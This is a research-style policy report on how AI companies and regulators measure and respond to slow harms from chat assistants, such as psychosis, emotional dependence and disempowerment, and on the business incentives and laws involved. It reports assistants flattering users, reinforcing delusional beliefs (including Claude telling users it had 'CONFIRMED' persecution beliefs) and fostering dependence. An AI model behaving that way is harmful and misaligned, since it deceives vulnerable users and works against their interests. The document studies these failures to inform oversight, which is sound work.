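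### What OpenAI has found in its conversation logs

A company can also run classifiers over its conversation logs, which cover every user and don't depend on survey responses. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2025, OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

That October, the company published estimates in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

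| Possible sign | Share of users in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million.

OpenAI cautions that some of these flags will be false, as with any detector of rare cases. It also warns that later figures may not be comparable, because its definitions and tools will change. It could solve much of that problem by running both the old and new classifiers on the same sample of conversations.

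In its May 2026 update on sensitive conversations, OpenAI reported that notes about earlier conversations had improved safe responses by 39% in difficult suicide and self-harm tests spanning several conversations. This is useful progress, but the tests score ChatGPT's replies and can't show whether fewer users are in trouble, and OpenAI published no new prevalence figures in the update. The notes also cover only self-harm and harm to others, so they don't help with emotional dependence.

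### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere, looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A person is disempowered when talking to an assistant gives them false beliefs, replaces their own value judgements, or leads them to act against their values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly rated a conversation's potential for disempowerment.

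A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" and described what happened in them. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group, so the researchers could study patterns without reading users' chats.

About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In some of these, Claude told users it had "CONFIRMED" their belief that relatives or government agencies were persecuting them. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some form of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software.

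Some conversations also contained signs that the harm had already happened. Users appeared to have adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. The true rates are probably higher, because many people never return to tell an assistant that its advice went wrong.

The team also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Thumbs-up ratings were more common than average in conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and in those where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average where users had acted against their values, probably because many of them had expressed regret. People apparently give lower ratings when they notice harm, and someone who believes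 something false has no reason to complain.

Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a better reply, so these ratings don't prove that users liked the conversations because they were disempowering. The ratings are still another reason not to train a model on thumbs-up ratings. Anthropic's standard reward model was less biased than the users. But when the researchers used it to choose among up to 32 replies to prompts designed to invite disempowerment, the share of disempowering replies barely changed, so relying on this reward model won't fix the problem.

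Among the rated conversations, disempowerment potential became more common during 2025, with a sharp increase around June. A shift towards riskier topics can't fully explain this, because the rate also rose within those topics. New Claude models may have contributed, but users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because the test of Opus's ratings was lenient. More than 95% were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels. If Opus rated a conversation "severe" and a human rated it "moderate", that would count as close agreement, even though the difference matters a great deal for the 0.076% figure.

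OpenAI has searched logs in another way, using models to find conversations in which the user's mood gets worse and then diagnose what went wrong (Sheahan, 2026, *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*). These conversations were about twice as likely as others to violate OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. This method can catch failures nobody thought to test for, such as ChatGPT ending eight replies in a row with the same offer. But it will tend to miss harm that people enjoy, including the false beliefs that Claude's users rated highly.

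### Why a prevalence figure is not a causal effect

OpenAI's 0.07% figure doesn't show that ChatGPT caused psychosis or mania in anyone, because some users would have these conditions anyway. If 0.05% of the same users would have had symptoms in a given week without ChatGPT, then ChatGPT is responsible for a net 160,000 of the 560,000 cases. If 0.09% would have had symptoms without it, then ChatGPT is preventing a net 160,000 cases. The logs fit both possibilities because they don't show what would have happened to the same people without ChatGPT.

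Weekly figures also don't measure how many people have a problem over a year. If 0.15% of users show heightened attachment each week, the yearly figure could be anywhere from 0.15%, if they are the same people every week, to 7.8%, if they are different people every week. The low figure would suggest a lasting problem in a small group, and the high one would suggest brief episodes in a large group. OpenAI could find out by following accounts over time. Sharma and colleagues couldn't, because they examined each conversation separately to protect privacy.

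A randomised comparison solves most of these problems, because both groups contain the same kinds of people and the company can use the same classifier for both. But a warmer model may lead people to reveal more distress without making them more distressed, and the classifier output would still show an increase in distress. In their paper on accumulative risks, Li and colleagues similarly argue that long interaction histories are useful evidence but can't replace studying users and their circumstances. A company that sees an increase in its logs should therefore also survey some people from both groups.

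### Donated chats and reports from clinics

Donated chat histories can show what happened before a crisis. If someone shares a year of conversations, researchers can check whether the delusions appeared before or after the heavy use began. Donors can also include chats from several assistants, which no single company can see in full.

The people who donate their chats are rarely typical, though. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that chatbots often reinforced delusional and even dangerous beliefs in the conversations researchers analysed. Those users volunteered their chats, so the study can show how chatbots reinforce such beliefs but not how often it happens among users in general. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a promising next step, a plan by UCSF and Stanford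 to compare patients' chat logs with their medical histories and treatment records.

Another model is the monitoring of drug side effects. Once a medicine is on sale, doctors and patients report suspected side effects, and regulators look for unusual patterns. This can catch rare, severe harm that trials were too small to detect. If 30 of every 1,000 reports about one assistant mentioned delusions, compared with 10 of every 1,000 about its rivals, that would be a reason to investigate. But one widely covered lawsuit could produce the same pattern by prompting more people to report delusions.

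Journalists have done much of this collecting so far. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, reports that more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists described their experiences to a newspaper. One forensic psychiatrist said that chatbots had intensified delusions in two of about 30 people she had evaluated for violent felony charges. These cases are serious enough to justify action, but they can't be used to calculate a rate of harm because nobody knows how many similar people used chatbots without harm.

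Health records at least give researchers a defined group of patients. PsyPost's *AI and mental health* describes a Danish study that searched more than ten million clinical notes, covering nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings. The search finds a case only if the patient mentioned a chatbot and a clinician wrote it down. Researcher Søren Dinesen Østergaard told Neuroscience News that the team was seeing only "the tip of the iceberg". The team also says it hasn't shown a direct causal link.

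*“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that in a similar study at a large medical centre, 61% of the patients whose psychosis was linked to AI were having their first episode. If this holds elsewhere, most of these people would have no history of psychosis to tell an assistant about.

### Consent and privacy

Phang and colleagues think users should know about experiments on emotional well-being and opt in to them. That seems right for surveys and for linking someone's answers to their chats. If researchers ask for consent first and randomise only those who agree, the groups will still be comparable, but volunteers may differ from everyone else, so the results may not apply to people who refused.

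Ordinary A/B tests already give people different models, usually without asking them about each test. Those tests are no safer for users if they don't measure harm.

Monitoring also puts very private conversations at risk. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that the company has a small team of human reviewers read chats in which users plan to harm others. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny group can't keep up with the disturbing material, and that one worker felt as if she were reading people's diaries for a living. If monitoring makes people confide less, the logs will become less informative.

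Research usually doesn't require a person to read users' conversations, though emergencies may. Phang and colleagues ran automated classifiers and stored only the labels, linked to an internal account number. This lets researchers follow people over time without keeping the text for the study. But a list of accounts labelled "potentially dependent" is sensitive too. Someone could steal it, or the company could use it to sell those people things. The company should keep the labels away from its advertising and product teams and delete them when the study ends.

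A company also doesn't need to monitor everyone to answer most questions. A few thousand volunteers are enough to detect a modest effect on average well-being. A company should scan hundreds of thousands of accounts only to detect rare, severe harm.

### Who should hold the data

Only the provider can randomly assign versions of its product and see how people use them. But it has a commercial reason to drop a study with an unfavorable result, and it can keep that result to itself unless the law requires disclosure. Outside researchers have less reason to hide unfavorable results, but they depend on the provider for access.

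It would help if the company kept the record of who had which version while a university or public body held the survey answers, with random codes linking the two. They would publish the plan before the study began and link the records only for the agreed analysis. With users' consent, an outside body could also combine data from several companies and see when people switch assistants. The company would still control the experiment, so the outside body would need a way to check that the company had assigned people to versions at random.

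### Deciding in advance what to do

Evidence is easy to dismiss if nobody has agreed beforehand what would count. After the month-long trial, OpenAI's safety researchers suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and the idea went nowhere until months later, after reports of severe harm. The company would have had much less to argue about if it had agreed on a sample size and a threshold before the trial.

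The thresholds below are only examples, but a company could commit to something like this before each study.

| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| In a randomised test, a version lowers well-being by at least 0.10 standard deviations after three months | Withdraw that version |
| In a randomised test, a feature such as memory increases emotional dependence | Switch it off by default and redesign it |
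| In a randomised test, signs of a rare, severe harm rise from 0.15% to 0.18% | Pause the rollout and ask clinicians to check flagged cases |
| The same signs rise in the logs, with no comparison group | Check whether the classifier or the users changed, then run a randomised test |
| Clinicians report several similar, severe cases | Restrict the behaviour involved while investigating the cause |
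| A test large enough to rule out a 0.10 drop in well-being finds no difference | End the holdout |

Severe harm justifies acting on weaker evidence, because wrongly restricting a feature for a month does much less damage than ignoring a real danger. For milder outcomes, a company should require stronger evidence. If it tests 20 unrelated outcomes at the 5% level, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm when the new version is harmless. It can avoid most false alarms by choosing one or two main outcomes in advance and confirming any other surprising result in a new group of users.

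## Would different business incentives change how assistants behave?

A company that has measured harm to its users still needs a reason to act on it. If the harmful version of an assistant earns more, anyone who wants to withdraw it has to persuade the company to accept less income. The financial pressure to keep that version depends partly on what customers are paying for.

### What each way of charging rewards

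| How the company earns money | Does it gain from return visits? | Does it gain from longer use? | Does it gain from real benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | Yes, because people who stop visiting tend to cancel | No, longer use only adds computing costs | If users notice the benefit |
| Fee for each unit of use | Yes | Yes | If whoever pays checks what the use achieved |
| Ads, with a charge per view | Yes | Yes, because there is room for more ads | If the benefit brings people back |
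| Ads, with a charge per click or sale | Yes | If the conversation leads towards a purchase | If the benefit brings people back |
| Payment by result | Very little | No | Yes, as far as the agreed result captures it |

Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and costs the company $5 a month in computing. If 5% of subscribers cancel each month, the average one stays for 20 months and leaves the company with $300. A more habit-forming assistant that cuts cancellations to 4% keeps the average subscriber for 25 months, which is worth $375. But if subscribers also use it twice as much, computing costs rise to $10 a month and the company is left with only $250, so the most profitable subscribers are those who use the assistant just enough to keep paying for it.

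虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), a Chinese article on OpenAI's finances, similarly argues that a $20-a-month subscriber who spends more time on ChatGPT brings in little extra money unless they upgrade, and may cost OpenAI more.

Businesses often pay for assistants by usage. According to 虎嗅网, Anthropic's prospectus shows that business users of Claude who don't use its coding tool, Claude Code, spend under $75 a month on average. The top 5% of those who do use it spend about 20 times as much. The spending may be worthwhile, but an assistant that writes all of a programmer's code brings in more usage fees than one that teaches the programmer to write it. An employer can check whether the code is worth the price but may not care whether the programmer is still learning.

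A tutoring company that earned $100 for each pupil who passed an exam taken without the assistant's help would have little reason to keep pupils longer than necessary. But if 70 of every 100 pupils would have passed anyway and the company raises that to 75, it earns $7,500, of which $7,000 is for passes it didn't cause. It could earn more by accepting only strong pupils. To pay only for the extra passes, the customer would need a comparison group. Paying for results would be harder still for a conversation about a divorce, because there is no agreed measure of whether it went well.

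Advertising can also involve payment by result, but the result is what the advertiser wants. According to OpenAI's guide for advertisers, they can choose between views, clicks and conversions, such as a purchase. An ad that leads to a purchase can count as a success even if the user would have been better off not buying anything.

### Retention without advertising

ChatGPT had no ads in April 2025, when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that flattered users. Return visits still mattered to OpenAI because it wanted more people to use ChatGPT and pay for it.

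In August 2025, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* promised not to measure success by time spent or clicks, and pointed out that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But it also said that OpenAI pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and that people ChatGPT helps may "subscribe for the long haul". This makes sense for a company that sells flat-rate subscriptions, since longer sessions don't increase its subscription income.

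Anthropic went further and refused advertising altogether. Its *Claude is a space to think* (February 2026) argues that people reveal more to an assistant than to a search engine, which makes them easier to influence. If a user mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant that depends on ads has a reason to look for something to sell. Even ads kept separate from the answers would give the company a reason to maximise how long users stay and how often they return, and Anthropic thinks such incentives tend to expand once revenue targets depend on them. Anthropic earns its money from business contracts and subscriptions, and promises to explain its reasons if it ever needs to revisit the decision.

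These are good reasons to avoid ads, but a company that sells subscriptions still gains when people come back. Claude had no ads when Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that could disempower them.

The companies' business models don't predict their test results very well either. On the benchmark by Huang and colleagues, OpenAI's models improved between April and September 2026, while OpenAI was expanding its ad business. In September they broke the benchmark's rules less often than Anthropic's Claude Opus models did. This suggests that refusing ads isn't enough to make an assistant behave well. It doesn't show that ads are harmless, because the companies differ in many other ways and advertising could take years to change a product.

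### From a launch pledge to a growth target

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as possible reasons to block a launch. It would be willing to block one based on testers' judgement or imperfect measurements, even if the A/B tests looked good. This was the right lesson, but outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI has kept the promise, because they don't see the models it blocks. OpenAI could fix this by publishing which versions it rejected and why.

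The next default model, GPT-5, was less validating than GPT-4o, as one would expect if the pledge had some effect. But some users found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that competition was fiercer than ever. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

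Suppose 1,000 people each use ChatGPT three days a week, or about 429 users on an average day. The company could increase that number 5% by attracting 50 more people like them or by getting the same 1,000 to come 3.15 days a week. Both count equally toward the target, but they could have quite different effects on dependence.

By the end of November, OpenAI was also letting users choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "friendly". Weekly users have since grown from about 800 million to 1.2 billion, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's coverage. Weekly totals don't show whether OpenAI met its daily target.

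The target shows that within six months of the August promise, managers at OpenAI saw a less flattering model as a commercial problem. Setting the target didn't break that promise, because OpenAI had never said it would stop counting return visits.

### Advertising and revenue in 2026

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads for adults on ChatGPT's free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), it promised not to let ads influence answers, not to optimise for time spent, and to put users' trust above revenue. Advisor Perspectives (2026) thought the promise about time spent would be the hardest to keep.

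ChatGPT's ad business has grown quickly. By October, it had more than 100,000 advertisers in 83 countries, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported annualized ad revenue of $1 billion in August. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, a major online shopping day that probably inflated the figure.

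Even the higher figure is only about 6% of OpenAI's revenue. It comes to less than $3 a year for each of the roughly 1.1 billion people who use ChatGPT each week without paying. A Go subscription brings in $96 a year at its American price. For now, OpenAI would gain much more by turning a free user into a subscriber than by showing that person more ads.

That could change. In April, OpenAI expected to earn $2.5 billion from ads in 2026, according to The Daily Upside. The published rates suggest about $1.3 billion at most, even if all of December matches the Cyber Monday rate. A company behind its target has a reason to show more ads or make them harder to ignore, and OpenAI plans to explore "more native" ways for businesses to interact with users.

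OpenAI keeps the system that picks ads separate from the one that writes answers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). The ad system turns the conversation into search queries to find matching ads, and another language model also reads the chat and suggests ads. This separation should stop an advertiser from buying a favourable answer. But managers can still launch whichever answer-writing model brings people back most often, which will also create more chances to show ads.

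OpenAI's January plan ruled out ads near sensitive topics such as mental health. If the ad system applies this rule well, a long conversation about depression earns no ad money, so advertising gives OpenAI little direct reason to prolong it. OpenAI's ad policies also count grief, loneliness and serious financial hardship as personal vulnerabilities. The ad system still has to detect these from the chat, and a lonely person who asks for a dinner recipe may give no sign of being lonely. Free users can also turn ads off, but they then get fewer messages a day.

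In December, OpenAI changed its main measure of success. *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) describes a memo in which the company's president, Greg Brockman, put "time-discounted revenue" first. 凤凰网 adds that Brockman called weekly users a proxy that still has to turn into revenue, and wanted most projects to have a time horizon of about six months.

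Discounting makes distant income count for less. At a hypothetical rate of 30% a year, $100 that arrives in two years is worth $59 today. Suppose a warmer assistant earns a company an extra $50 now but loses it $80 in two years, when disappointed users leave. The company loses $30 overall, but after discounting, the result is a gain of about $3. All companies discount the future to some extent, but the higher the rate, the less financial reason they have to avoid harm that appears slowly.

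The new measure might also help in some ways, because a team that has to show revenue gets less credit for getting a free user to open the app once more a day. *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Brockman also told staff to resist pressures that "get in the way of the mission". But 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI still plans to increase weekly users, and subscribers who come back are still worth more than those who leave.

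The memo came at a difficult time for OpenAI. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, roughly 20% below the company's expectations. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that insiders blame customers for not increasing their spending. OpenAI says it's still growing rapidly, with ads and business sales expanding. Either way, this is a hard time for OpenAI to reject a version that users would pay for.

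### Why one company's restraint may not last

Suppose two companies each decide whether to restrain engagement design or push it. Pushing it could mean, for example, choosing the version that gets the most return visits. These payoffs are invented and show each company's profit.

| | B restrains | B pushes |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 6, B gets 12 |
| A pushes | A gets 12, B gets 6 | A gets 8, B gets 8 |

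If B restrains, A earns 12 by pushing and 10 by restraining. If B pushes, A earns 8 by pushing and 6 by restraining. Pushing earns A 2 more in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both push and earn 8, although each would have earned 10 if both had restrained. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

Suppose that pushing carries an expected cost of 3. If its rival is restrained, A then earns 9 by pushing and 10 by showing restraint. If its rival pushes, A earns 5 by pushing and 6 by showing restraint. Any expected cost above 2 makes restraint the better choice whatever the rival does. Both companies then earn 10 without paying the cost, so they might welcome a rule that applied to both.

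If only A faces the cost, A restrains itself and earns 6 while B pushes and earns 12. A's users benefit, but some of them may leave for B. A company that adopts a strict internal rule alone is in A's position, so it has good reason to want the same rule for its rivals.

An expected cost is the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size, so a 10% chance of losing 25 comes to 2.5 and would be enough. But mistakes about which companies to penalize weaken the effect. If a company that pushes faces a 30% chance of a penalty and a restrained one faces 10%, pushing adds only 20 percentage points to the risk, and the penalty has to be above 10. If nobody can tell the two apart, no penalty of any size works. Better measurement can therefore deter pushing as much as larger penalties can.

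Companies that compete year after year could also restrain each other without outside help. Suppose each company restrains itself until the other pushes, then pushes forever. The first to push earns 12 instead of 10 for one year, then 8 every year after that. Restraint pays if each company values next year's profit at least half as much as this year's. If it takes two years to notice that a rival is pushing, that threshold rises to 71%. Such a truce would be fragile because companies don't see each other's launch decisions.

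The example assumes that pushing engagement attracts users. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people liked extra flattery less. If that's generally true, companies have no reason to add flattery, so no penalty is needed. But companies act on what they believe will attract users, and the Code Orange message shows that OpenAI's managers thought their safer model was losing out.

### What a company could change internally

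The most direct internal remedy is for the company to block launches that score badly on a measure of users' welfare. The effect of this rule depends on whether the company needs evidence of harm to block a launch or evidence of safety to proceed. Suppose a new version lowers well-being by 0.10 standard deviations, and the company blocks a launch only when a test shows statistically significant harm. A test with 400 people per group would miss this harm about 71% of the time. By running small tests, the company could keep the rule and almost never block a launch.

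The company could instead launch a version only if the test rules out harm as large as 0.10 standard deviations. The harmful version would then pass only about 2.5% of the time, however small the test. But a harmless version would pass only 29% of the time with 400 people per group, compared with 80% for about 1,570. This rule gives product managers who want to launch a reason to pay for a good test. Because it would slow releases, it's better suited to big changes of tone or memory than to every minor update.

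The company also has to decide who can overrule the veto. In April 2025, the staff who doubted the GPT-4o update could raise concerns but couldn't stop the launch. A welfare team that reports to the head of product has much the same problem. A stronger arrangement would let only the chief executive or the board overrule the veto, and would require them to do so in writing and give their reasons to an outside reviewer.

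Staff also need to be able to reject a popular version without losing money, as a manager could if their bonus depends on daily users. Removing usage from the bonus formula is worthwhile, but many employees at AI companies also own shares. If a missed growth target lowers the share price by 2%, someone with $1 million in shares loses $20,000, which could easily be as much as the bonus. Share ownership matters more as OpenAI prepares to sell shares to the public in 2027. The company could pay the welfare team mostly in cash, or delay part of executives' pay until long-term studies report results.

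An outside board can help if it has real power and hears about decisions in time. In 2025, OpenAI set up a council of experts on mental health and human-computer interaction. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company planned to ask the council how erotic conversations might affect users' well-being, after Altman had announced that adults would be able to have them. The council could still influence the details, which is less power than being able to block the feature.

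Even a board with formal power may struggle to enforce a decision that employees and investors oppose. OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023 and rehired him within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, though that dispute wasn't about harm to users. A narrower power, such as delaying one launch for 60 days, might be easier to enforce because using it wouldn't put the whole company at risk.

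Google's decision to show fewer ads after long experiments is the best evidence that internal measures can change a company's behaviour, but showing fewer ads also earned Google more in the long run. A company can follow a long-term measure much more easily when it agrees with profit. The real test of a veto is whether the company would block a version of the assistant that harms users even though they keep paying for it.

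### What outsiders could change

Insurance could give companies a financial reason not to build assistants that push engagement. An insurer that can detect this behavior will raise a company's premium to match the legal claims it expects, and the company will do better to stop if the increase exceeds what it gains from pushing engagement. If the insurer can't tell which companies do this, it will charge them all the same premium. Insurance then makes the problem worse, because the insurer covers claims that the company would otherwise have to pay itself. To tell companies apart, insurers would need claims data, which barely exist for harm that develops slowly, or a test of user welfare that predicts claims.

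Large customers can act sooner. A school system could refuse to buy an assistant unless pupils who use it do at least as well as other pupils on exams taken without it, and an employer could ask for a similar test of its programmers' skills. These buyers have some bargaining power. OpenAI, for example, is offering California's government agencies 50% off usage, according to EconoTimes. But a company can sell schools a restrained version and keep pushing engagement on everyone else. A contract would protect other users only if it also covered how the company chooses its consumer models, and few buyers are big enough to demand that.

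*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, proposes regular independent audits of AI advertising systems and strict separation between the teams that optimise ads and those that align models. Audits could catch a company that secretly lets advertisers influence answers. Separating the teams is also sensible, but an executive above both could still choose the version with the best return rate, so auditors should also review launch decisions.

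A duty of loyalty goes further than a duty of care, which requires reasonable precautions against harm. It would forbid a company from using its position to benefit itself at its users' expense, much as lawyers and trustees must put their clients' interests first. A company that tested two versions of its assistant and knowingly launched the worse one because people returned to it more often would break this duty, even if its tests were thorough.

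A duty of loyalty fits approval-seeking well because it covers the company's choices as well as the assistant's answers. It would help less with a fasting plan that is dangerous because of facts nobody disclosed. Dependence falls in between, since a company can be loyal to its users and still not know that it's harming them. The company might even prefer not to find out, so the duty should also require it to check for harm.

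The duty of loyalty also has to leave room for ordinary business. Every price benefits the company at the user's expense, but few people would call a subscription fee disloyal. A workable duty could focus on hidden conflicts. The company would have to record which version of the assistant did better for users and which did better commercially, and justify any launch where the two differed. Even then, professionals who owe loyalty don't always act on it, and a lawyer who charges by the hour still gains from a longer case.

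There's little evidence yet on how well insurance, purchasing rules or a duty of loyalty would work for AI assistants. Public complaints pushed OpenAI to withdraw the GPT-4o update, but that kind of pressure works only when people notice the harm.

### Choice, paternalism and gaming

Some users want the products that these remedies would restrict. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people who protested when OpenAI retired the model, and some who tried to recreate it. Their protests had already persuaded OpenAI to bring it back for paying customers in August 2025. A psychologist told the reporter that a friendly chatbot could help isolated people practise social skills, but that losing one could feel like losing a friend.

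Adults' choices deserve a lot of weight, and a company can hurt people by removing a model they depend on. But choosing a "friendly" setting is different from being given a friendlier model because it won an A/B test, since a person who picks the setting knows about it and can change it back. Companies could respect choice by offering the friendly setting openly, telling people what long-term studies have found, and not making the most engaging version the default.

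A company can also be paternalistic when it decides what counts as well-being. Someone may prefer an evening with a chatbot to one with friends and be right about what suits them. This is a strong objection to maximising a welfare score, which would push everyone towards the same kind of life. It's a weaker objection to a minimum standard, because a company doesn't need to decide how many friends people should have before it refuses to launch a version that makes users lonelier by their own account.

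Companies can also game a welfare measure. If a harmful version has a 20% chance of passing a test, a team that tests five slightly different versions has about a 67% chance of getting at least one pass. Even the stricter rule would let it through about 12% of the time. Managers could also choose the survey question that makes their product look best, or ask it just after a pleasant conversation. An outside body should therefore choose the questions and dates, count every attempt, and keep some measures secret until the company has committed to a version.

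## What do laws and courts require of developers for slow or hidden harm to users?

Some laws now require developers to refer suicidal users to crisis lines, remind people to take breaks or avoid encouraging emotional dependence. But none of the laws described here requires developers to track the same users for months and report how they fare. People can also sue over harm that has already happened, but they have to prove that the assistant caused it.

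How far a legal measure can reach depends on what it acts on.

| The measure acts on | Example | Hidden user context | Dependence | Approval-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single outputs | Refer a user who mentions suicide to a crisis line | Only if the user reveals the danger | Hardly at all | Only obvious flattery |
| Product design | Ban features that encourage dependence | Partly, through safer defaults | Yes, if the feature is a cause | Yes, if it covers how the company chooses models |
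| Tracking of outcomes | Report how users fare over time | Can identify groups at risk | Yes | Can reveal the harm, but doesn't remove the motive |
| Payment for harm | Compensate an injured user | Mainly if the company could have foreseen the danger | Yes, but causation is hard to prove | Yes, especially if records show that the company knew |

### China's rules on emotional dependence

China has gone furthest in regulating dependence. Its measures on human-like AI interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's translation of the full text, sets out several duties that go beyond filtering content:

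- Providers may not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users psychologically or induce dependence.
- If a provider finds that a user is becoming overly dependent, it must remind them prominently, for example in a pop-up, that the content comes from AI.
- After every two hours of continuous use, the provider must remind any user to watch the time.
- When a user asks to leave, the provider must stop promptly and may not keep the conversation going to hold them.

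The rule about goals nearly covers approval-seeking, because it applies to what the company wants as well as what the assistant writes. But a company that chooses models by how often users return could say that it aimed to make a popular product and that any dependence was a side effect.

The measures also ban excessive catering to users, but translations differ on what that covers. City-Yuwa's version bans catering that induces dependence or addiction *and* damages the user's real relationships. The English summary in Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) has "or" instead. Under City-Yuwa's version, an assistant could flatter people into relying on it without breaking this rule, as long as their real relationships weren't damaged.

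The final measures weakened the draft's duty to look for dependence. The Express Tribune reported that the draft expected providers to assess users' emotions and their level of dependence. The final measures require providers to identify safety risks facing users and to be able to warn them about dependence, but contain no explicit duty to assess it. The pop-up duty begins only when a provider finds signs of dependence, so a provider that doesn't look for them is less likely to have to show one. Regulators could close this gap by interpreting the requirement to be able to warn users as also requiring providers to look for dependence.

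Providers must also submit safety assessments when they launch a service, when new technology changes it significantly, and when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessments must cover how long people use the service, how old they are, how the provider handles crises, and what users complain about. They don't have to cover whether users have become lonelier or more dependent.

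China's fines are tiny for a large company. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, puts the maximum at about $30,000, for violations that actually harm someone's life or health. Losing access to the market is a bigger threat to companies than the fines, because regulators can also order a provider to shut the service down and app stores must act against apps that break the rules.

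The measures exclude work assistants, question-answering services and educational tools that don't involve ongoing emotional interaction. They therefore don't cover a chatbot that does a pupil's maths homework, no matter how much skill the pupil loses. A general assistant is harder to classify because the same person may use it for both spreadsheets and comfort.

### Which assistants count as companions?

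American states have the same problem. New York's law, *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier interactions to personalise later ones, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. It excludes any system "primarily designed and marketed for providing efficiency improvements" or for research or technical assistance.

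California's definition is broader. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers a system that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across interactions. It excludes bots used *only* for purposes such as customer service or productivity. Based on the wording alone, ChatGPT probably counts as a companion in California but may not in New York, where OpenAI can argue it's mainly a productivity tool.

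Even a broad definition doesn't help much if the duties are narrow. Both states require a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, including a referral to crisis services when a user expresses them. New York requires operators to make "reasonable efforts for detecting and addressing" such expressions, and its attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations. Neither law would help someone with an eating disorder who only asks for a fasting plan.

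California's other main duties apply to users whom the operator *knows* to be minors. The operator must tell them they're talking to AI, take reasonable measures against sexual content and, at least every three hours in a continuing interaction, show a notice that "reminds the user to take a break". A teenager who gives a false age can easily miss these protections. So can adults, who account for most of the early lawsuits. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), only two of the eight cases discussed in the plaintiffs' motion involved minors, and one of the people who died was 48.

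From July 2027, operators in California must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. That number could rise because of more users or better detection. The state would learn much more if the report also showed how many people used the service and what happened to those who were referred.

An earlier version of the bill also included a duty to take reasonable steps against "engagement-maximizing strategies that manipulate users emotionally", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The legislature dropped that duty, which was the part most relevant to approval-seeking, before passing the bill.

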